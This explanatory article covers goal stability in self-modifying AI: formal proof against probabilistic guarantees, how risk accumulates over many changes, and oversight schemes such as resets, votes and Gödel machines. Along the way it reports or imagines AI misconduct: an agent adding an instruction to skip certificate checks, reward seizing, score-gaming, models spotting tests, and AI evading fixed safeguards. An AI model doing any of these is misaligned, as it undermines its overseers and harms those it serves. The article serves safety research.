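# Formal proof and strong probabilistic guarantees for the goals of advanced AI

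## What a guarantee about an AI's goals would have to say

Goal stability means that an AI's goals stay the same, or within a stated distance of the original, as the AI learns, changes itself or builds other systems to carry on its work. It became a research problem in the early 2000s, when a few writers on AI risk began to think about machines that could redesign themselves. One side of the debate that followed holds that only mathematical proof can keep such a machine's goals fixed over many changes. The other side thinks proof is unattainable or irrelevant, and hopes to rely on well-supported probabilities instead.

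Suppose a hospital network puts an AI in charge of ordering medicines and gives it the goal of keeping shortages low, where a shortage is any day on which a patient lacks a drug they need. The AI may edit its own code, and over a year it makes forty thousand edits, which include speeding up its forecasts, tidying its database and replacing its planner with a better one. One edit merges two formats for patient records and accidentally drops everyone in transit between hospitals. The line of code that names the goal hasn't changed, but the AI now works towards a different goal, which is to minimise shortages among the patients it still counts. It might even discover that it can improve its score by keeping people in ambulances.

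*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which something milder has already happened. The experiment used Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both a second agent that does the tasks and its own procedure for making edits. The experimenters planted tasks that relied on self-signed certificates, which are website credentials that no outside authority has vouched for. The editing agent then added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean ones. They inherited an unsafe practice rather than a new goal, but a changed goal could be passed on in the same way.

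### The vocabulary

An AI's *goal system* consists of the parts that determine which outcomes the AI works towards. It may be explicit code or be spread through a trained network. The hospital AI's goal system includes both the line that names the goal and the record format, because the format also determines which shortages count.

A *self-modification* is a change an AI makes to its own code, to its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts) or to the software around it. The term also covers an AI replacing itself with a new system. A *successor* is the system that results, or any system that an AI builds to continue its work. Self-modification is hard to separate from ordinary learning. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), one reader objected that any agent that takes in information is modifying itself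 all the time. Others gave the example of a pocket calculator, whose memory changes while its rules stay the same. The distinction between memory and rules is less useful for a network that keeps training while in use, because it learns by changing its weights.

A *specification* is a precise statement, in a formal language, of the property that the guarantee covers. "Patients get their medicines" is too vague to be one. "No edit changes which patients the shortage count includes" is more precise, but someone would still have to translate it into logic and define which pieces of code each word refers to.

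A *formal proof* derives a statement from stated axioms, and a computer can check every step. A *probabilistic guarantee* is a justified upper limit on the probability of a specified failure, under stated assumptions. It has the form Pr(F | A) ≤ ε, where F is the failure, A is the set of assumptions and ε is the limit.

Either kind of assurance can be used in a *gate*, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed self-modification. A gate is *sound* if it never accepts a change that violates the specification, and a verifier, the program that does the checking, is called sound in the same sense. Soundness alone doesn't make a gate useful, since a gate that rejects every change is sound. A harder case is a proposed change to the gate itself. Pu and colleagues note more generally that when a system revises the mechanism by which it improves, developers have to reassess the checks on later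 updates.

If the specification mentions anything outside the computer, such as whether a ward runs out of insulin, the guarantee also needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The guarantee holds only relative to that model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of this approach. It calls for every safety-critical AI to come with a world model, a specification and a verifier that connects the two. The verifier could produce a proof, a bound on probability, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing power grows.

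The definition of goal stability includes the phrase "within a stated distance" because perfectly fixed goals may not be desirable. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, considers both goal stability and restrained goal change, and favours a flexible mix of the two. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an AI with the explicit values of 1800, which might now be fighting to re-establish slavery. It adds that most random changes to an AI's values would be worse still. It tentatively proposes a goal that refers to what people would ask for if they knew more and could think faster. Such a goal can stay fixed while the conduct it recommends changes.

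### Four claims in one sentence

A developer who announces that an AI's goals are safe could be claiming any of these:

1. The specified goal is the right one.
2. The system has that goal.
3. The system's changes preserve the goal.
4. The system acts on the goal.

Goal stability covers only the claim about preservation. The hospital AI could keep its goal through all forty thousand edits and still do harm. Low shortages might be the wrong goal, because the easiest way to achieve them is to hoard drugs that other hospitals need. Training might have given the AI a related goal instead, such as pleasing the pharmacists who rate its orders. Or the AI might have the right goal but a bug in its planner.

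Even a near-certain guarantee that an AI will preserve its goal would not make it safe if the goal were wrong. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated the problem of maintaining an "abstract invariant" in a self-modifying goal system from the problem of finding an invariant that does not wipe out humanity. An AI trained to make people smile might keep its goal faithfully and cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky's list of easier ways to destroy the species included self-improvement by deduction, at close to 100% certainty, around an invariant that the AI's designers had misunderstood.

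Yudkowsky thought at the time that preservation was the easy part, "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". But by 2013, the *Tiling Agents* post said that choosing a basic decision rule for self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities was an open problem.

Early researchers gave less attention to whether the system has the specified goal at all, a problem that now looks at least as hard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an AI may fail to internalise even a correctly specified goal. If the reward signal comes from human approval, an AI could maximise the signal by seizing the mechanism that issues it. A gate meant to preserve the specified goal will then preserve whatever goal the system actually learned, just as reliably when that goal is a mistake the developers would have wanted to correct.

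### Motives and outcomes

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues used the term Friendly AI for AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". They thought it might be possible to guarantee what an agent is trying to do, given its knowledge, without guaranteeing that it would bring about good results. Their example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Inspecting Deep Blue might well have shown that it searched the tree of possible moves for winning positions rather than losing ones, but could not have shown that it would win, since that also depended on Kasparov.

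They had two reasons for thinking this promising. The first is that code runs on a chip, which is almost perfectly deterministic, whereas the world outside is full of surprises. Exact reasoning about how an agent rewrites itself may therefore be possible where exact reasoning about its tactics is not. The other reason has to do with mistakes. An agent whose tactic fails can update its picture of the world and try again. During self-modification it may have to make a million code changes in a row, none of them catastrophic, and a change that corrupts the goals also corrupts whatever would have prompted the agent to undo it. (Whether small risks per change really add up to a large one is a separate argument.)

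An AI might help preserve its own goals. Omohundro (2008) observed that some changes a system could make to its own software would stop it from meeting its goals, which gives the system a reason to avoid them. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that he knows would make him want to. But they added that the AI must correctly foresee what its modifications will do. Good motives give an AI a reason to check its edits, but they do not make the checks more reliable. The hospital AI did not want to forget the patients in ambulances, but it merged two file formats without foreseeing that it would lose track of them.

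A guarantee about motives also leaves out outcomes, which are what most people care about. Patients want their insulin, and an AI that sincerely tries to supply it may still fail. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore aim at outcomes, with specifications that describe which effects on the world are acceptable. This requires a world model that, on their definition, covers all the AI's potential future effects that bear on the specification. That requirement is small for a chess program but enormous for an AI that runs a supply chain, and early writers seem to have retreated to motives partly because they did not think anyone could meet it.

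### Two readings of a probability

A guarantee that the chance of a corrupted goal is below one in a thousand could mean that fewer than one in a thousand of the edits that pass the gate damage the goal system, which is a frequency. It could also mean that the evidence justifies at least 99.9% confidence that a particular successor has the original goal, which is a degree of belief. The successor either has that goal or doesn't, so in this second sense the number measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim that it does.

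The computer scientist John Rushby explains the difference with a coin. Even someone who knows exactly how biased a coin is cannot predict the next toss, and that uncertainty is a property of the coin. Someone who has just been handed the coin is also uncertain about its bias, but can reduce that uncertainty by tossing it, or by learning how the mint makes its coins and how similar ones have behaved. Software involves both kinds of uncertainty. A program with a bug fails on certain inputs every time, but which inputs it receives is a matter of chance. The engineers also do not know how many such bugs there are.

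A frequency can only be measured across a population of cases. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, which is a meaningful frequency because there were many bridges. Edits passing through a gate are also a population, though a varied one, since an edit to the display code is not much like an edit to the planner. There is no such record for the first AI able to design its own replacement, so any probability attached to its goals will be mostly a degree of belief.

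The two readings can be combined. Rushby distinguishes correct software, which conforms to its specification, from perfect software, which never fails in operation however long it runs. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but we can ask how probable it is. That probability is the share of programs that would never fail, out of all those that comparable engineering might have produced for the same problem. On this view, a formal proof is very strong evidence of perfection because it establishes correctness. It doesn't raise the probability to one, because the specification itself may be wrong, as it would be if the hospital's ordering code provably matched a specification that omits ambulances.

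### What every guarantee takes for granted

Advocates of proof in this debate never claimed that it was unconditional, though it has that reputation. In the 2013 post, Yudkowsky wrote that proofs are "as strong as their axioms" and that the aim was not a feeling of absolute safety. For a proof about a running AI, the assumptions include a working proof checker, hardware that behaves as described and, where the specification covers things outside the machine, an accurate world model.

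A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. If the guarantee is Pr(F | A) ≤ ε, then the overall probability of failure, read as a degree of belief, obeys

Pr(F) = Pr(F | A) · Pr(A) + Pr(F | not A) · Pr(not A) ≤ ε + Pr(not A).

A formal proof that F cannot happen sets ε to zero but doesn't change Pr(not A). If ε is one in a billion and there is a 1% chance that the assumptions behind it are false, the overall limit on the probability of F is just over 1%. A proof resting on the same assumptions would lower that limit by one-billionth, to 1%. The two kinds of assurance still aren't equal, because they usually rest on different assumptions, and some assumptions deserve far more trust than others.

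Assumptions are easiest to miss in testing. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. If human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive aggressively around them, the figure may no longer hold. With AI models, the problem can come from the system being tested. In its November 2026 *Notes*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 of capability. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like bait. A failure rate measured in the alignment tests applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test.

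### From written goals to trained networks

People in the early debate pictured an AI whose programmers had written down its goal system. Deep Blue's engineers, for example, could point to the code that scored chess positions. Today's leading models are instead trained networks with billions of weights and no line of code that specifies a goal. Proving anything about such a network's goals is itself a hard problem.

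These changes are already happening. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company was merging into its codebase as of May. Anthropic said that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people, but warned that the rare misalignment in present models could compound if models came to build their successors. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers were still in control, though METR saw signs that fully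 autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed code change before it merges, because engineers could no longer review code as fast as Claude produced it. When the company ran the reviewer on its past code changes, the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer is useful but far from a sound check, and the result covers only bugs, which are much easier to specify than a change of goals.

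## Whether small risks of goal change add up

The main argument for proof is that even tiny risks add up to a large one if an AI takes them often enough. A reviewer that misses some faults may be good enough for a single change, but an AI that keeps rewriting itself makes many changes.

### The accumulation formula

Let p be the probability that one change corrupts an AI's goals, and suppose that every change carries this same risk, however the others turn out. The AI gets through one change unharmed with probability 1 − p, and through N changes with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one corruption is therefore

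1 − (1 − p)^N.

For small p this is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), so the total risk depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of corruptions. If p is one in a million and the AI makes a million changes, Np is 1 and the total risk is about 63%. If p is one in a billion, the total risk over a million changes is about 0.1%.

| Risk per change | 40,000 changes | 1 million changes | 1 billion changes |
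|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 4% | 63% | almost 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.004% | 0.1% | 63% |
| One in a trillion | 0.000004% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

To keep the total risk of goal change below 1%, the hospital AI would need a risk per edit of about one in four million over its forty thousand edits, or one in a hundred billion over a billion edits. Reading code carefully cannot make the risk that low.

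N is hard to pin down because it depends on what counts as a change. Splitting the new planner into a thousand small edits doesn't make the job a thousand times as dangerous. Training can adjust a network's weights millions of times without anyone treating each adjustment as a separate risk to its goals. A value for p is therefore meaningful only with a rule for counting changes.

The risk can also vary from change to change. If change number n has risk p_n, and failures are still independent, the chance of never failing is the product (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3)… As long as every p_n is below 1, this infinite product is greater than zero exactly when the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … is finite. For example, if the risks are 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, they add up to just over 1.1%, and an AI that kept changing itself forever would have a 98.9% chance of never corrupting its goals.

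Risks can shrink with each change and still have an infinite sum. If the nth change has a risk of 1%/n, failure is certain in the end, but the cumulative risk of failure grows slowly, reaching about 13% after a million changes and 19% after a billion. If the nth change has a risk of 1%/n², the cumulative risk never goes above about 1.6%.

In online discussions of Yudkowsky's argument, critics suggested that the risks might shrink with each change. Defenders asked what would make them shrink. An AI might use its growing computing power to check each change more carefully than the last, but something would have to make it adopt that policy. It could just as easily accept a small constant risk to save computing power. For the risks to shrink, its checking would also have to improve faster than its designs became harder to check. A gate can keep the sum of the risks finite by allowing each change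 a smaller share of a fixed total risk than the last, provided it can estimate the risks correctly.

### Why a long proof is as reliable as a short one

The formula doesn't apply to a formal proof. Yudkowsky explained why in a September 2005 mailing-list message, which MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* reproduces. For all anyone can prove, the axioms might be inconsistent. But if they are consistent, Yudkowsky wrote, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because there are "no independent sources of failure".

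If each step in an ordinary argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error, ten steps carry a 1% risk of error, and ten thousand steps almost certainly contain one. In a formal proof, each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and a program can check that it does. If the axioms are true and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, every line is true, however long the proof is.

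Consistency is a weaker condition than truth, since consistent axioms can still imply falsehoods. But if consistent axioms that cover basic arithmetic prove a claim such as "this program never overwrites that file", the claim is true. If it were false, running the program for long enough would expose a counterexample. The axioms could then prove that the counterexample exists, which would contradict their proof of the claim.

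In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) used chip design as a model. Engineers can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it is made, so they have good reason to prove the design correct. Theorem-proving software of the time could not do this alone, because the number of possible steps grows too quickly, and a person checking ten billion steps would miss errors. The engineers therefore guided the software towards a proof and had a machine verify it. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI modifying its own code might combine the two abilities, inventing large designs as people do and checking them as reliably as a machine. The chapter presented this as one way for an AI to remain "knowably stable in its goals". In the 2005 message, Yudkowsky had hoped that provably correct rewrites would be manageable for an AI that could reason at least as well as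 a human mathematician, which was then a distant prospect.

The machine check is essential. MIRI gives the example of a digital signature scheme that Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007 as provably secure. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed it was easy to break. One of the proofs, only four pages long, contained an error that nobody had noticed.

Even if every change passes its proof check, some risk remains, because a false axiom or a bug in the proof checker could undermine every certificate the AI produces. A million certified changes would then share one source of failure rather than each adding its own.

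Some independent risk returns whenever someone has to translate a new part of the system into logic. When the hospital AI adopts a new record format, for instance, a person or program must state formally which records describe patients. Each translation is a fresh opportunity to leave out the ambulances. (There is also a logical obstacle when an AI tries to prove that successors with its own proof system are safe.)

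Yudkowsky later described the aim as a billion self-modifications in a row with no significant independent chance of a critical failure. Proof from axioms was an obvious place to start, but he said a working solution might resemble logic without the AI proving theorems about its own changes. MIRI said more bluntly of AI, "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." But MIRI did not expect anyone to verify a whole AI, and thought developers might design only the top layer of control for formal proof.

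The accumulation formula shows that if each change carries a constant, independent risk of altering the goals, enough changes will almost certainly alter them. Proof is one way to avoid such risks, but the formula doesn't justify MIRI's "definitely". Supporters of proof doubt that ordinary care could do as well. They ask us to imagine a careful researcher, copied into a computer, who tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to their own brain while keeping the same values. They expect the researcher either to end up with very different values or to work out how much confidence each change requires, realise that human reasoning can't supply it, and stop. Sceptics answer that people already predict themselves and each other fairly reliably without formal proofs. That is true, but nobody has tested such predictions over a billion edits to a brain.

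### One shared flaw

The weakest part of the accumulation argument is the assumption that changes fail independently. A million changes to the same AI share a design, a checking procedure and a group of developers, so whatever makes one fail may well make others fail too.

Imagine a 1% chance that the checking procedure has a flaw that would corrupt the AI's goals at the very first change, and no other risk at all. The total risk is 1% after one change and still 1% after a billion. More generally, let q be the probability that the flaw exists and r the probability that, if it exists, it does damage at any given change. The total risk is

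q · (1 − (1 − r)^N),

which never exceeds q.

With q at 1% and r at one in a thousand, the risk that the first change corrupts the goals is one in 100,000, and the risk over a million changes is 1%. Putting the one in 100,000 figure into the accumulation formula would wrongly give 99.995% for a million changes. However the failures are connected, the total risk lies between the largest single risk and the sum of all the risks. For a million changes at one in a million each, that range runs from one in a million to certainty.

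Successful changes can also be evidence against a shared flaw. If r is one in a thousand and the first thousand changes go well, the probability that the flaw exists falls from 1% to about 0.4%. After ten thousand successful changes, it is below one in a million. But a clean record is only weak evidence against flaws that rarely cause failures. If r were one in a billion, ten thousand successful changes would leave the probability at almost exactly 1%. The calculation also holds only if somebody would notice a corrupted goal.

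A real system would have risks of both kinds. With a 1% chance of a shared flaw and an independent risk of one in a million per change, the total risk over a million changes is about 64%, and nearly all of it comes from the independent risk. Cutting the independent risk to one in a billion per change brings the total down to 1.1%, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. Past that point, it makes more sense to look for mistakes in the specification and the checker than to make individual changes safer.

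It isn't always obvious which kind of risk a failure belongs to. The edit that lost the patients in ambulances looks like an isolated slip, but it might have got through because the checking procedure never examines record formats. In that case, similar edits will get through too.

Critics proposed another way to stop risks from accumulating, based on martingales, which are random processes whose expected next value always equals the present one. The AI gets a score between 0 and 1 for how secure its goals are, where 0 means that it has lost them for good. A change may turn out to raise or lower the score, but it is allowed only if the expected score afterward is at least as high as the current one. An AI that starts at 0.99 then has at least a 99% chance of never losing its goals, however many changes it makes. The expected score stays at or above 0.99, and because no score can exceed 1,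 the probability of a score above zero must be at least as large as the expected score.

A constant independent risk can't satisfy this condition for long. If every change has a 1% chance of sending the score to zero, each successful change must raise the score by about 1% to compensate, and an AI that started at 0.9 would reach the ceiling after about ten changes. Risky changes therefore need to bring a benefit that offsets the risk, perhaps by producing information that makes later changes safer. Defenders of proof replied that this mostly redescribes the problem. The mathematics is sound, but nobody had said what the score would measure, or how to establish its expected value for changes unlike any the AI had made before.

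### Whether later versions would repair the damage

In the accumulation formula, corrupted goals stay corrupted. But a later version of the AI might find and fix a fault that its original designers missed. Suppose each change to an undamaged AI corrupts its goals with probability p, and each change to a damaged one repairs them with probability s. Over the long run, the share of versions with damaged goals is p/(p + s). If p is one in a million and s is 1%, that is about one version in ten thousand, no matter how many changes the AI makes.

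This is plausible for ordinary bugs. A slow planner gets in the way of almost any goal, so the AI has a reason to fix it. But an AI with a corrupted goal would judge the corruption by that same goal, so the hospital AI would see nothing to fix in a count that leaves out the ambulances. A bug in the part of the AI that identifies bugs could even lead it to introduce more. For damage of this kind, s may be close to zero, in which case the accumulation formula applies again.

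The AI could still find out what its designers had intended. One defender of proof compared this with learning the mass of the Moon, since the AI would learn another fact without changing what it wants. An AI might correct errors in its reasoning, because competence is useful for nearly every goal, but it would have no similar reason to adopt the goal its designers had in mind.

The Hyperagents experiment offers some evidence that faults can persist. The instruction to skip certificate checks remained through further rounds of improvement on clean tasks, presumably because it did not lower the agents' scores there.

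Repair from outside is more promising. Developers can compare a new version with an old one and restore the old one, if the AI lets them. Before adopting a change, a cautious AI could run copies of itself with and without it. If the change removed one of two bugs that had been cancelling each other out, the test might reveal the remaining one, and the AI could go back to the earlier version. All these methods need a record of the original goal that the changes cannot damage.

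### Copies, resets and votes

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman considered how an institution run by AI could keep such a record and act on it for millions of years. They had in mind roughly human-level AI, and suspected that people could eventually learn to give it the intended values. They claimed that such stability is technically feasible, not that it is desirable, and warned that it could make badly chosen values permanent.

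Digital error correction makes it easy to preserve the text of a goal. If a stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year, a single copy has a 63% chance of flipping at least once over a million years, as the accumulation formula shows. A system could instead keep three copies and, once a year, correct any copy that differs from the other two. An error would then survive only if at least two copies flipped in the same year. The probability of that is about three in a trillion per year, or about three in a million over a million years. More copies in different places would protect longer documents and guard against local disasters. Each copy can still fail at random, so this is not a proof that the bit will survive, but the risk is negligible.

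An AI may not act on the values in its files, however. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an AI has to learn new facts and new ways of handling problems. If its values consist of many learned habits and intuitions, as human values seem to, then learning could change them. Their remedies include:

- For a novel or high-stakes decision, start a fresh copy of the original AI and tell it only what it needs to know. Several copies could receive different briefings, in case the briefing itself influences the answer.
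- Frequently return AIs that do routine work to a well-tested state.
- Where a job requires a long memory, have other AIs with less exposure supervise and retest the one doing it. They may not understand every action, but they could block catastrophic ones.
- Put decisions to a vote among many AIs with slightly different backgrounds, which would cancel out drift that is effectively random.

Voting can be remarkably effective. If five independent copies are each wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least three err together. The probability is

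10(0.01)³(0.99)² + 5(0.01)⁴(0.99) + (0.01)⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about once in 100,000 votes. That is still too often if the votes decide whether to accept a million self-modifications. With eleven copies, a wrong majority occurs less than once in two billion votes, and the total risk over a million changes is about 0.04%.

These figures hold only if the copies make mistakes independently. If all five copies always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, as often as a single copy. If they share only a tenth of their mistakes, the majority is wrong about once in 1,000 votes, which is a hundred times as often as with independent copies. Copies of one trained network have identical weights and tend to fail on the same inputs, so the proposal relies on their different backgrounds to make their mistakes less alike. Even then, a vote can't correct a flaw that was in the original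 AI.

A reset also erases whatever the AI has learned since the last one. An institution that is content with human-level AI can accept this loss. But a self-improving AI that returns to its starting point after every hundred changes never improves very much. If it keeps its improvements, the original version has to judge a successor that may be much more capable than itself.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. But some of the methods they considered are drastic. A cautious institution could keep its AIs away from any input that made them behave strangely, and in the extreme case could halt philosophical and technological progress, which an AI that has to keep improving cannot do.

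### Goals that correct themselves

Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build general AI, wanted goals to stay stable without giving up so much flexibility. His *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010) calls an AI *steadfast* if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period. A friend had joked that a self-modifying AI needed a traditional Chinese parent to nag it about its original goals, and Goertzel realised that this described a design he already had in mind.

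In that design, a fixed component outside the AI scores possible futures by how well they meet the goal. The AI can replace its operating program, the program that predicts the results of its actions, and the program that searches for better programs. A fixed metaprogram supervises the replacements and chooses the operating program with the best expected score. Another fixed component tests each candidate predictor against past data. The goal includes preserving this arrangement.

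The same outside evaluator therefore judges every new program, so if one version departs slightly from the goal, the departure does not become the standard for the next. Goertzel conjectured that one could prove that such an AI would keep its architecture, assuming that the evaluator worked as intended and nobody interfered with the hardware, but he did not finish the proof he began. He thought it would be harder to build an evaluator that could update the goal as the world changed while keeping to the goal's original spirit. An evaluator built on the same plan would need another evaluator to judge it, and the series would eventually have to end with something else, such as a person or fixed code.

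By 2024 Goertzel no longer believed that fixed components would work for AI at or above the human level. He thought the adaptable parts would often find ways around the fixed ones, and that an AI could persuade or bribe others to change what it could not change itself. He doubted that guardian AIs would help unless they had suitable motives. He instead proposed metagoals, which are goals about how an AI's other goals may change.

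The mathematics behind his goal-stability metagoals is the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the function that takes the AI from one state to the next when it modifies itself, and let d be a measure of the distance between states. F is a contraction if there is some c below 1 such that, for any two states x and y,

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y).

In a suitable space of states, applying F repeatedly then leads to one particular state, which F leaves unchanged. Goertzel uses probability distributions over states rather than single states because an AI's development is partly unpredictable.

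The theorem guarantees that the AI settles down, but it might settle a long way from where it started. To limit drift from the original goal, we need to know how much error each change introduces. Suppose that each change shrinks the existing distance from the original goal by a factor c and then adds an error of at most e. If d_n is the distance after n changes, then

d_(n+1) ≤ c · d_n + e.

Starting from zero, this gives

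d_n ≤ e(1 + c + c² + … + c^(n−1)) < e/(1 − c).

With c = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the distance is at most 0.01 after one change, 0.019 after two and about 0.065 after ten, and it never reaches 0.1. If c is 1, so that nothing shrinks, the bound is 0.1 after ten changes and 1 after a hundred, and it keeps rising. Values of c just below 1 still allow a good deal of drift, because the long-run bound at 0.99 is ten times as high as at 0.9.

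A real system could keep c below 1 by checking its records against an outside source. For the hospital AI, we could measure distance by the share of patients missing from the shortage count. Before each edit, the AI compares its records with an outside list and restores at least a tenth of the missing patients. If no edit drops more than 1% of all patients, the missing share stays below 10%. But the AI's edits must not affect the outside list. If the AI compiles the list from its own merged records, the comparison restores nobody and c is 1.

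The same holds for goals in general. The system needs an uncorrupted record of the original goal, a way to detect departures from it, and a motive to correct them that survives when other parts of its goals have drifted. The correction also has to work on every kind of departure. Developers might retrain a network to match the original's behaviour on ten thousand test prompts, but its behaviour on other inputs could stay the same. Then c would be 1 for the goal system as a whole, however good the test results looked. The measure of distance matters too, because it could count dropping a random 1% of patients and dropping every patient on dialysis as equally small changes.

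Goertzel's argument concerns contraction on average, a weaker condition. If e is an average error rather than a maximum, the average distance stays below 0.1, but an individual AI may drift further. At any given moment, the probability that it has drifted by 0.5 or more could be as high as 20%. A rare large error might also carry the AI so far that its goals no longer lead it to return. If every change has the same small chance of causing such an error, the risk accumulates as before.

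In more flexible versions of the proposal, the metagoal and even the measure of distance can evolve. The AI could then appear to be getting closer to its old goals only because it had changed how it measured distance. The restrained goal change that Goertzel also allows can still add up to a large change. An AI that moves by 0.001 in the same direction at every step will have moved by 1 after a thousand steps. Goertzel acknowledges that he has only sketched the proofs and that his approach is unlikely to provide absolute guarantees.

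### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel also objected to the wider case for provably safe AI. In a 2010 essay, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes at length in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, he criticised what he called the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then known. This was the idea that building advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel identified four claims behind it:

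1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. An AI with roughly human values would probably soon develop values with little or no respect for ours.
3. Once AI reached a certain level, it would probably improve itself so quickly that people had little hope of stopping it.
4. Such a rapid takeoff would probably end badly unless it began with a provably friendly design.

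He found the claim about random minds fairly plausible but agreed much less with the other claims. He argued that human values already take many forms and seem robust. He expected AI to approach the level of a highly intelligent human somewhat gradually, and thought a sudden takeoff before then was unlikely. He also doubted that provably safe AI was possible, because friendliness is hard to define and a capable AI would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He preferred to build early systems and study both their ethics and their intelligence empirically.

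The faster an AI improves itself, the more risk can build up between inspections. If people inspect it after every hundred changes and can undo any damage, the risk builds up over a hundred changes and then starts again, whereas with a million changes between inspections it builds up over all of them. Goertzel's empirical approach therefore depends on slow progress and on inspectors who can recognise a corrupted goal. If he is right that human values are robust, people could also tolerate more drift. A distance of 0.1 might be harmless if many variations on our values are acceptable, but disastrous if small departures ruin them.

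Hanson was also sceptical that one unnoticed machine could take over the world within a month. Even if one could, he thought there was only a remote chance that its creators could constrain it with a provably friendly design. But he expected uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world to give machines values different from ours. He compared this to the way our values differ from our ancestors', and considered it tolerable, if not ideal. He thought that forming a world government to prevent it would be more dangerous. Neither proof nor error correction inside a single AI addresses this kind of change. Even if every AI kept its goals perfectly, the most common goals among AIs would still shift towards those of the systems that spread fastest.

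## Self-modification that waits for a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical statement can refer to itself.

### How a Gödel machine changes itself

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world by some ordinary method, such as learning from rewards, and may do it badly. The other searches for proofs.

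The designer states the goal as a utility function, which gives a number to each combination of a machine state s and a state of the surroundings, Env. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward the machine can expect from the present time t until the end of its life at time T:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

For the hospital AI, the reward r might be 1 on a day without shortages and 0 on any other day.

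The proof searcher works from axioms that describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's state
- the rewards, and the costs of computing and acting
- the surroundings, perhaps only as a set of possible probability distributions
- the starting state, including the full text of the initial software
- the utility function.

It also has the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. Software can contain its own description without circularity, because a program can print its own text.

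The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Such a program can only add a line by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what is in the machine's memory at a given time, so it cannot write an invalid step. Each program has a prior probability P, which is higher for shorter programs, and in round i it runs for 2^i · P steps. A program with a prior of 1 in 1,024 gets one step in round 10 and 1,024 steps in round 20. If a program needs f steps to write a useful proof, the whole search takes at most a few times f/P steps. The factor 1/P is manageable for very short programs, but it is about 10^30 for a program with a hundred binary digits.

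The search is for a proof that, at some moment t in the near future,

u(switch to the new program at t) > u(keep the present software at t).

Once the machine has a proof, it checks that time t has not passed, waits until t, and hands control to the new program. The new program may overwrite everything else, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side covers whatever the present software might do later, including finding a better rewrite. Suppose the hospital AI finds a planner that would prevent five days of shortages a year, but its axioms imply that another week of searching would probably turn up one that prevents twenty. The AI then can't prove that it should adopt the first planner and stop searching, though it might prove that it should adopt that planner and keep searching. Schmidhuber calls a switch that passes this test globally optimal, meaning it is better than waiting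 for any alternative the present search could find.

### What the proof preserves and what it assumes

A Gödel machine may overwrite or even delete its utility function, along with its axioms. But it must first prove that the future after the rewrite is better by the original utility function, and that future includes every later rewrite the new program would make. Later versions may work towards something else only if that is better by the original utility function. This is an indirect kind of goal stability, and a single proof has to cover the whole chain of changes.

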